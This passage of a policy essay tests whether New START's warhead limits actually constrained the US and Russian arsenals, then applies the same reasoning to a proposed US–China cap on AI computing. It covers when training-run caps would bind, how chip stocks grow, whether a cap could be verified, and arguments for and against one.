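Russia continued its long-running modernisation programme. In May it successfully tested its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, for the first time in four years. At one base it had been loading only about two new Yars missiles a year. It has also started preparing silos so that the Yars can replace its 78 single-warhead Topol-Ms. If each Yars carries three warheads, the change will eventually add 156 warheads. On 11 November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization expressed regret that Russia's offer to preserve New START's limits had come to nothing, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).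 Sputnik is Russian state media, so its report is evidence of what Moscow wanted people to hear but does not establish how many warheads Russia had deployed.

On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no limits on their arsenals. Two days later Lewis still described American uploading as something that might happen eventually.

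The newest estimates can be put roughly into New START's terms by adding the warheads on missiles and counting one for each bomber.

| | Last official count | Estimate for early 2026, by treaty rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,419 (March 2023) | About 1,410 |
| Russia | 1,549 (September 2022) | About 1,600 on missiles, plus up to 70 for bombers |

The American force had barely changed. The estimate for Russia is above the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads even without bombers, yet Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia appears to have remained below the limits. Their total may include warheads for submarines under repair, which the treaty would not have counted, or it may be slightly too high. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether Russia is above or below the limit.

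Both estimates also date from within weeks of the treaty's expiry, so they give a baseline for any growth but cannot show what happened during the rest of the year. Lewis's launcher figures for the two countries are even older, from September 2022.

### What would count as evidence

If New START's limits were holding back the United States or Russia, that country's deployed arsenal should grow once the limits are gone, starting with the delivery systems to which it can most easily add warheads. A lack of growth has several possible explanations.

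| Explanation | What should follow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling was binding | More warheads on submarines within a year or two, and later on land-based missiles | Neither side grows for years, although both could |
| The ceiling had slack | Neither side grows, even when it has the means | One side grows without any new threat |
| Factories and workshops are slow | Growth begins as new missiles and skilled workers become available | Production recovers but the force stays the same size |
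| Each side is holding back because the other is | Both stay near 1,550 until one exceeds it, and then the other follows | One side grows and the other does nothing |

Slow production constrains both sides. Kadlec told Congress that modernising land-based missiles, submarines and bombers at the same time was straining budgets and industry, according to Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base. In Russia, sanctions and the demand for conventional weapons in Ukraine have probably slowed missile production. But neither country needs new missiles to put stored warheads on submarines, so factory delays will be a poor explanation if the submarines still carry their present loads in 2028.

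Restraint is harder to rule out because Russia's promise depends on American behaviour. If Russia would have added warheads in 2026 but held back to keep the United States at 1,550, the ceiling still had an effect after the treaty expired, though an observer who saw no growth might wrongly conclude that the treaty had never mattered. Putin's offer covered one year, and he said Russia would consider in 2027 whether to continue. Russia's actions then may be more informative than anything it did in 2026.

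The missing data makes small changes hard to see. If Russia raised the load on three Borei submarines, with 16 missiles each, from four warheads per missile to six, it would add 96 warheads. Kristensen's estimate of Russian missile warheads in 2011 was off by 122, so an estimate with a similar error could miss that increase.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little ten months without visible growth should change anyone's mind. Someone begins by thinking it equally likely that the ceiling was binding or not. If it was binding, there might still be an 80 percent chance of seeing no growth so soon, because uploads are slow and outsiders could miss them. If it was not, the chance might be 95 percent. After seeing no growth, the probability that the ceiling was binding is

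0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95) = 0.46

The probability that the ceiling was binding has fallen only from 50 percent to 46. After five years with good data, the chance of seeing no growth if the ceiling had been binding might be just 20 percent. Seeing no growth would then lower the probability from 50 percent to 17.

Growth would be stronger evidence that the ceiling limited arsenals, but only for the years in which they grew. If the United States adds warheads in 2028 because China has more than 1,000, the ceiling would have constrained it that year had it still applied. That would not show how many warheads the United States would have kept without the ceiling in 2018, when it was planning mainly against Russia.

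## Applying the test to a cap on AI computing

Some researchers want the United States and China to limit AI by agreeing on a compute cap, much as Washington and Moscow agreed to limit missiles. The cap would limit either the computing used to train an AI model or the stock of AI chips a party may operate. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and models trained with more operations have generally been more capable.

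The critics' argument about missiles applies here too. If governments accept a cap only after growth in computing has stopped, the cap may simply record the slowdown. A cap above present levels would then change nothing, because it limits computing only if computing would otherwise grow past it. But a cap below present levels would force immediate cuts even if growth had stopped, unless computing was about to shrink that far anyway.

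### What a cap could limit

An agreement could limit the operations in a single training run, the stock of installed chips, or spending. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the total operations in a run from the hardware's speed in operations per second. It mentions proposals for closer scrutiny of any run above 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and any cluster of chips faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that speed would need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to finish a run of 10²⁵ operations.

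Outsiders can detect installed chips more easily than training runs, but less easily than missile silos. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI computing, studied a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They worked out its electrical capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite pictures, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Because that range is so wide, a cap on chips would need declarations and inspectors.

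A cap would also need a rule for counting chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times. If a treaty counted every chip as one, a country could replace its H100s with B300s and have about two and a half times the computing power under the same cap. SALT I had the same weakness because it limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry.

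Spending is the worst of the three to limit. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the amount of computing a dollar buys has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, a constant budget buys 2.2 times as much computing after two years and more than seven times as much after five.

Another kind of cap limits what companies do with their chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15 percent of their computing on making models more capable, and use the rest for serving customers and safety work. Their example company starts at 64 percent, so the cap would force it to reduce that share even if it never bought another chip.

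If the company kept growing, the cap would act like a delay. If its total computing grew 2.5-fold a year, as AI chip sales do now, then after about 19 months 15 percent of the new total would equal the 64 percent it uses now. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in which AI systems do the research that improves AI.

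### When a cap on training runs would bind

Suppose the largest training run so far used C operations, and the largest run grows by a factor of g each year. After t years it will use C × gᵗ. The cap L starts to bind when the two are equal, which happens after

t = ln(L/C) ÷ ln(g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four to six.

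A high cap of 10²⁸ operations is 20 times the size of that run, so the formula gives ln(20) ÷ ln(5) = 3.00 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 1.9 years.

Those 1.9 years start in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, so the cap would begin to bind around May 2027. Counting from December 2026 would give a date in late 2028, but that assumes nobody has trained a larger model since Grok 4. Developers seldom publish how much computing they use for training, and given the fivefold yearly trend, someone has probably trained a model with several times as much as Grok 4.

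| Yearly growth in the largest run | Years from July 2025 until a cap of 10²⁷ binds | Cap of 10²⁸ | Cap of 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 5-fold | 0.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.7 | 7.4 | 13.1 |
| None | Never | Never | Never |

At fivefold growth, doubling the cap postpones the date by only 5.2 months. Even if negotiators' proposed caps differed by a factor of ten, the resulting dates would differ by only 17 months.

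Growth may slow, for at least two reasons. Part of it has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI finds have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and on the present trend developers will reach that length around 2027. If runs stop getting longer and nothing replaces that growth, the yearly increase falls from 5 times to about 3.6 times. Even if the slower rate had applied since July 2025, the cap of 10²⁸ would bind in late 2027, only six months later than at the faster rate.

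The other reason is the supply of chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their computing faster than the world as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI points out that once the leading companies hold most of the world's AI computing, their growth will depend more directly on chip production. If the largest run then grew only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do now, it would reach the cap of 10²⁸ in late 2028. The critics' worry applies to the bottom rows of the table, where growth has nearly or completely stopped.

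It does not apply to a much lower cap that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in November 2025. MIRI thinks that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement, the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any above 10²². The limit is 500 times smaller than the Grok 4 run, so the formula gives a negative answer:

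ln(0.002) ÷ ln(5) = −6.21 ÷ 1.61 = −3.9 years

The fivefold trend implies that the largest training run passed the proposed limit in 2021, almost four years before Grok 4. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit. Complying would mean cutting the largest run by 99.8 percent. The cut would be just as large if AI investment collapsed, because companies would still own chips that could exceed the limit.

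Both caps can be checked against the speed of existing hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* rates that site at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The next table assumes that chips average 40 percent of their rated speed during training. It ignores memory limits, which would stop a small cluster from training a very large model.

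| Hardware | Run of 10²⁴ | Run the size of Grok 4's | Run of 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 2.5 years | 1,250 years | 25,000 years |
| Horinger | 4 hours | 3 months | 5 years |
| Colossus 2 | 14 minutes | 5 days | 3 months |

Colossus 2 could already reach the high cap in about three months, which makes a date in 2027 look reasonable. MIRI's limit would bind in both countries, since Horinger could reach it in an afternoon. MIRI also wants governments to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored buildings, because anyone cheating with a smaller cluster would need years for a single forbidden run (first row).

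A cap on operations may not limit capability for long. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. Suppose that the operations needed to reach the same performance fall by two-thirds each year, a rate invented for illustration. A model as capable as Grok 4 would then fit under a limit of 10²⁴ after ln(500) ÷ ln(3), or 5.7 years. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would restrict research into more efficient training and let a technical body change the limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, using tests of what new models can do.

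### Why less spending can still mean more chips

A stock of chips changes in the same way as a force of missiles. Each year some wear out or become too costly to run, and new ones arrive. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing, loses 20 percent of its stock a year and has been buying 60 units a year. An investment slump then cuts purchases to 40. After a year the country has

100 − 20 + 40 = 120 units

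Purchases have fallen by a third, but the stock has grown by a fifth, to 120 units. A cap of 110 would require a cut of 10.

| Units bought each year | Stock after one year | Cut required by a cap of 110 | Level at which the stock would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 140 | 30 | 300 |
| 40 | 120 | 10 | 200 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 50 |

The stock stops growing only when purchases drop to 20 units a year, a third of their old level. At 40 units a year, it keeps growing towards 200 units, where the 20 percent lost each year equals the 40 units bought. Under the cap, the country could buy 30 units in the first year and then 22 a year to replace what it loses.

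Russia's missile force in the 1990s was like the bottom row, because the country was building far too few missiles to replace its old ones.

Current AI purchases are near the opposite extreme. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. With growth that fast, most of the stock is new. If companies bought 100 units of computing power this year, they bought about 40 last year and 16 the year before. If 20 percent of the existing stock is lost each year, the total is now about 147 units, and about 29 of those will be lost next year. The stock would shrink only if purchases fell from 100 units to below 29.

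Spending would have to fall even more steeply, by around 80 percent if each dollar buys 49 percent more computing next year, because 29 units would then cost what about 20 cost this year. The 20 percent loss rate is only an assumption, and in a slump companies might switch off old chips sooner to save electricity. But even with a loss rate of 40 percent, spending would have to fall by nearly two-thirds.

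### Where investment is heading

Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion a year. It also finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Very large data centres take about two years to build, so developers have probably already started or planned most of those that will open by the end of 2028. Meta's Hyperion, for example, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times the current capacity of Colossus 2.

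Companies are borrowing heavily to pay for this. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that AI financing is growing very fast and is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks this makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. It estimates that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

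The Bank also calculated that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX could owe a total of just over $4 trillion, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). The figure includes existing debt, leases, guarantees and commitments to buy equipment, so it is not a forecast of losses or a measure of future chip purchases.

These obligations make the no-treaty path easier to predict in the short run and harder to predict later. A company that has signed leases and purchase contracts can't easily stop buying next year. But if investors lost confidence, companies might struggle to finance the next round of data centres. An estimate of computing in 2027 can therefore rely heavily on contracts and construction sites, while an estimate for 2030 has to allow for either continued growth or a crash.

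Governments might find a cap easiest to accept just after such a crash. If they set it at the existing stock of chips, it would require no cut as long as purchases stayed low. It could still restrict them once investment recovered, as New START's warhead limit probably came to restrict Russia after new missiles arrived. The critics would be right that the cap had no effect when it was signed, but that might no longer be true five years later.

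### Whether China would resemble Russia in 2010

In 2010 Russia was well below New START's limit on deployed launchers, while the United States was above it. An equal limit on AI chips could put China in Russia's position. Estimates of the gap vary:

| Source | Date | American computing for each unit of Chinese computing |
|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 2025 | 5 |
| Freedom Frequency's *America and China* | November 2026 | About 7 |
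| Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* | October 2026 | About 9 |

The 2025 figure covers only large AI systems, counted in the country where they are located, so the table does not show that the gap has widened.

The gap between the largest individual sites is wider. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, though the share would be 5 percent using Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. Only two other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

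Suppose the United States has 90 units of computing, China has 10, and each accepts a ceiling of 60. The United States has to give up 30 units, while China can add 50. In 2010 Arbatov called New START a treaty about American reductions, and a Chinese official could say the same about the computing cap.

But China's computing is growing, while Russia's launcher count was flat or falling. Horinger had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 81,000 by August 2026. China's stock would reach the ceiling of 60 in about two years if it grew 2.5-fold a year, or in more than four if it grew by half each year. China's slack would therefore be temporary, whereas Russia's lasted as long as New START did.

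Under the cap, the United States would give up far more than the initial 30 units. If stocks grew 2.5-fold a year without a treaty, the American stock would reach about 560 units after two years. Meeting the cap would then require a cut of 500 units for the United States and just over two for China. The United States and Russia already had similar numbers of deployed warheads in 2010, and New START left them roughly equal, whereas an equal cap on computing would remove a nine-to-one American lead.

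China's path without a treaty also depends on American policy more than Russia's ever did. US export controls keep the best American chips out of China and make it harder for Huawei to produce good ones. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But it also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to triple over the same two years, which would cancel much of Huawei's gain.

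Washington could change this path quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing than its own factories could supply until at least 2028 or 2029. If China agreed to a cap only in return for such sales, it might end up with more computing than without the agreement. The treaty effect for China would then be negative, even if China never broke the limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, instead recommends coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

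Rented computing complicates the count because Chinese companies can use chips in foreign data centres without importing them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure is a forecast, and it holds only if Washington lets foreign data centres keep serving Chinese customers. The 2026 figure alone is more than twelve times the capacity of Horinger. A treaty that counted chips by the country where they are located would leave most of this capacity out of China's total. Counting them by the user's country would include it, but inspectors would have to find out who was renting which chips.

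*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow China. Chinese developers can train their models on the output of American ones (distillation), and they may also steal American models and algorithms. If American models were weaker, Chinese companies would gain less from either. Russian missiles did not age faster when the United States emptied its silos, but a cap that binds only the United States could still hold back Chinese AI. Comparing China's chip stock with its ceiling would miss this effect.

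The comparison therefore fits best for chips in the first few years of an equal ceiling. It also holds for a high cap on training runs, since Horinger alone would need about five years to reach 10²⁸ operations. It fails from the first day under MIRI's limit, because both countries would have to stop training models they can train now.

### A six-week delay and its effect

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the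 delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

When forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, added the delay to their model, the median result was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even doubling it would give a delay of less than a week.

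Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. Six weeks is how long Anthropic held back one training run, which matters for its position against competitors. Two to three days is an estimate of how much that pause will delay dangerous capabilities, which is the equivalent of a treaty's effect. The estimated delay is much shorter than the pause because Anthropic continued its research in the meantime.

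A limit's effect can also be larger than the announced figure. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. This wait is a third as long as the other delay, but it applies to every new model, and each model helps to build the next. The AI Futures Project has modelled such waits, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate how long they would delay superintelligence.

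| Restriction | Announced length | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| One delay to pretraining | At least 6 weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Wait after every new model | 14 days | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| The same wait, by Gould and Bostock's estimate | 14 days | 37 days for superintelligence |
| Longer wait after every new model | 60 days | 126 days for superintelligence |

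The waiting periods assume that companies keep to them for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. All four rows come from the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent support. They are estimates of B, the path without the restriction, and have the same weaknesses as Podvig's forecasts of Russian warheads. Nobody has yet been able to check the four estimates against what happened.

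A cap on training runs needs the same conversion from operations to time. On the present trend, halving the largest run sets its size back 5.2 months. AI capabilities would be delayed by less if developers used the idle chips for experiments and found ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

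## Judging whether governments would sign a cap that costs them something

MIRI's proposed cap would force companies to give up nearly all of the computing in their largest training runs. The history of missile treaties suggests a pessimistic argument about whether governments would ever sign such a limit:

1. Governments sign limits only on what they already plan to do.
2. AI investment is rising, so a cap low enough to matter would fall below what countries plan.
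3. Therefore governments will not sign a binding cap until investment falls, and by then the cap will require no cut.

If both premises are true, no government will sign a binding cap during a boom. But neither premise supports the other part of the conclusion, that a slump would lead governments to sign.

### Whether governments sign only what they already plan

The first premise, that governments won't sign caps that require real cuts, is too strong, although they do seem to sign such caps only rarely. The Moscow Treaty fits the premise well, since it copied a number that Bush had already announced. But New START probably required real cuts from both countries, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the ships that its members had to scrap.

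Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, explain why governments give up some weapons and keep others by weighing a weapon's military value against how horrible people find it. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but governments have widely renounced only chemical weapons, because nuclear weapons are so useful to their owners. They conclude that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that aren't especially valuable. Advanced AI looks like a poor candidate by that standard.

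They also think it may be easier to ban a weapon before militaries depend on it, as governments did with blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed. These bans may have been easy to sign because few governments had to give up plans for such weapons, which would fit the premise.

The United States and China have given up little in their agreements about AI so far. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also agreed to hold talks that the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In Shenzhen in November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve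 humans, Bessent says*), but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*).

None of these steps limits anyone's computing. We would expect this if the premise is true, but a harder negotiation might also begin this way. START I took almost ten years to negotiate, and these talks are a few months old.

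### Why arms control is rare even when both sides would gain

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the main obstacle to arms control is inspection, not the loss of weapons. In their model, one state can arm, and another can respond by building weapons of its own or attacking. They assume the first state would arm without an agreement, since otherwise there would be nothing to negotiate. Every agreement in the model therefore holds a state to fewer weapons than it would otherwise build. Both states can still gain, because an agreement saves them the cost of an arms race.

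The first state might cheat in secret. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, cheating does not pay as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not succeeded yet. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheating side loses once it is caught. G is the gain from arming successfully, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

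Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The right side is then 7 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so the other state must detect at least 63 percent of attempts. If G rises to 50, it must detect 88 percent. A secret lead in AI might be worth a great deal, so a compute cap would need very reliable monitoring.

But inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement. If they learn enough to help their own country win a war or an arms race, the inspected state is safer refusing them. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring is both good enough to deter cheating and limited enough to be safe for the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

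Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Inspectors who looked closely enough to confirm the weapons were gone would also have learned how to reach him.

The same problem helps explain which weapons governments limited between the world wars. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory making civilian planes could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had.

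Coe and Vaynman's theory is better at explaining which agreements governments can monitor than how much those agreements require. They count SALT I as a success because satellites had made it possible to check, but Downs and colleagues judged it shallow. Still, the theory undermines the first premise, because it gives governments a reason to reject even a limit that would leave them better off. A record of treaties that required little may partly reflect what governments could check.

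### Whether inspectors could check a compute cap

A large data centre is hard to hide, like a battleship, because of its size and power use. But like an aircraft factory, it can serve different purposes, since the same chips can serve customers, analyse intelligence and train a forbidden model. It can also be built faster than a battleship. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far.

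Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, worries that better monitoring technology could make agreement harder. To confirm that a training run stayed under a limit, inspectors might ask for records of chip use, network traffic and the training work itself. These records could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing and which sites do national-security work. A country that fears this will restrict the data. Its rival will then be less sure that the country is complying and will ask for more access.

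Negotiators have reconciled inspection with secrecy before. In the 1980s American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that they could not accept the same terms. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles that the two countries signed in 1987 gave inspectors much less access. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Daley wants something similar for computing, so that inspectors could confirm that a run was legal while learning as little else as possible. He cautions that nobody knows whether this could work against a determined state.

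### Whether rising investment rules out a binding cap

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them give figures for a strict cap on training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The largest training runs have probably passed even the highest of these, so all four caps would probably limit developers to smaller runs than the largest they have already done, at a time when AI spending is rising fast.

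But the investment plans belong mainly to companies. Washington and Moscow gave up weapons they owned when they signed missile treaties, whereas a compute cap would fall first on private firms. That could make a government more willing to sign, because someone else would pay, or less willing, because those firms and their investors would lobby against it.

Some evidence suggests that Washington will impose such costs when it sees a security reason. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) recount this in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. The measure was national and required nothing of China, so it shows only that the US government will sometimes restrain a leading American developer.

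Governments might not sign during a slump in AI investment either, because a cap as low as MIRI's would still require an enormous cut. They might also become less interested in a cap if AI looked less powerful. Leaders' beliefs about the danger probably matter more than the level of investment.

### The case against any cap

In an article published in July 2026 by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg give reasons to reject a cap whether investment is rising or falling. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and limit. They regard it as a general-purpose technology, in which countries compete over computing, chip factories, skilled people and electricity. The same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment.

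This is a strong objection to limits on how people use AI. It is weaker against a cap on training, because a developer needs thousands of chips for a large run before there is any model to misuse. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking chips, since they want strict export controls on hardware and cloud access, including on "the chips already in the wild". A government able to enforce those controls could do much of what enforcing a compute cap requires. Smuggling and cloud rentals that defeated the controls could also weaken a cap.

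Their second argument is that China is behind, so it gains by slowing the leader. An equal ceiling would indeed make the United States give up far more computing than China. The two presidents' remarks in Shenzhen in November also fit the argument. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But a Chinese government sincerely worried about AI would probably have taken the same position as Xi.

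Stronger countries sometimes sign treaties that favour the weaker side. The United States ratified New START even though it had to make most of the launcher cuts. But the two sides already had similar numbers of warheads, so the United States had less to lose than it would under an equal compute cap.

Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat, because American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies while the Communist Party could ignore it at home. They put the chance that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero". Russia's removal of warheads before New START's 2018 deadline is a reason to be less certain. But inspectors could visit Russian bases and check individual missiles, and no one has yet shown that they could check computing equally well.

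### The case that a shared danger would make a cap worth signing

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that their cap would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of secrets through inspections, and hurting industry and financial markets. They also say that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to it. They argue that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

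A calculation shows how much depends on that belief. Suppose a catastrophe would do a country 1,000 units of harm, a cap would do it 20, and an agreement would halve the risk of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe without a cap | Expected loss avoided | Worth a cost of 20? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | Yes |
| 4% | 20 | Break-even |
| 1% | 5 | No |

A government can move from the bottom row to the top without any change in investment. A boom could even cause that move, if faster progress made the danger seem closer.

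The two camps disagree mainly about which AI to fear. Dodge and Hochberg mostly fear the rival's, and they write that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is "a better one". Scher and colleagues fear any superintelligence, including one built at home. If they are right, winning the race does not make the winner safe, and a country that gives up its lead loses much less than it seems to.

Leaders have at least begun to take the idea seriously. Worries about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). So far this has led to talks and a channel for incidents, but no limits.

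In his proposed terms, Finke assumes that the signatories would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He notes that this earlier fear led countries to accept international nuclear inspections they might otherwise have thought too expensive or intrusive. But his main evidence for a similar fear of AI is a statement signed by leading figures in the field, who cannot make commitments for their governments.

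### Agreements that ask for less

Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement. Daley examines one possible early step, in which the United States and China would tell each other in advance about every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to train less, so the step resembles a missile treaty that requires no cuts but gives each side information about the other.

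The country in the lead might refuse even this. Daley points out that a country expecting a decisive and lasting advantage would lose something by warning its rival, so his bargain works best when both countries expect any lead to be temporary.

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, want restraint to begin before a technology becomes part of military systems and hard to remove. They doubt that treaties that count objects suit AI, and want governments, AI companies and weapons experts to agree on rules early. A conference of more than 100 experts in California in April 2026 led to seven principles, including that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of nuclear weapons. The principles would be easy to accept while few systems conflict with them. But they contain no ceiling, so it would be hard to show later that they had changed anyone's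 plans.

### How four kinds of cap behave in a slump and a recovery

A government that does want a ceiling has to choose its form before it knows how investment will change. In an invented example, a country has 100 units of computing when it signs, and forecasters expect its stock to grow by half each year. Without an agreement, the stock would reach 150 units after one year, fall to 140 by the third year because of a slump, and recover to 300 by the fifth.

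The fixed cap is 120 units. The tightening cap starts at 120 and falls by ten a year. The third cap is 80 percent of the original forecast, so it rises from 120 to 270 and then to about 608. The fourth cap is also fixed, but at 200, well above the stock at signing.

| Required cut | Year 1, boom | Year 3, slump | Year 5, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 30 | 20 | 180 |
| Tightening cap | 30 | 40 | 220 |
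| Cap set at 80% of the forecast | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap signed with slack | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The fixed cap is the easiest to understand, but it requires its largest cut during the recovery, when companies most want to buy, so a government may leave at that point. A fixed cap on training operations also weakens as training methods improve. If methods improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then after five years a run at the limit could produce a model that would have needed 243 times as many operations at the start. Observers would see this when new models trained just under the cap matched older ones that used far more computing.

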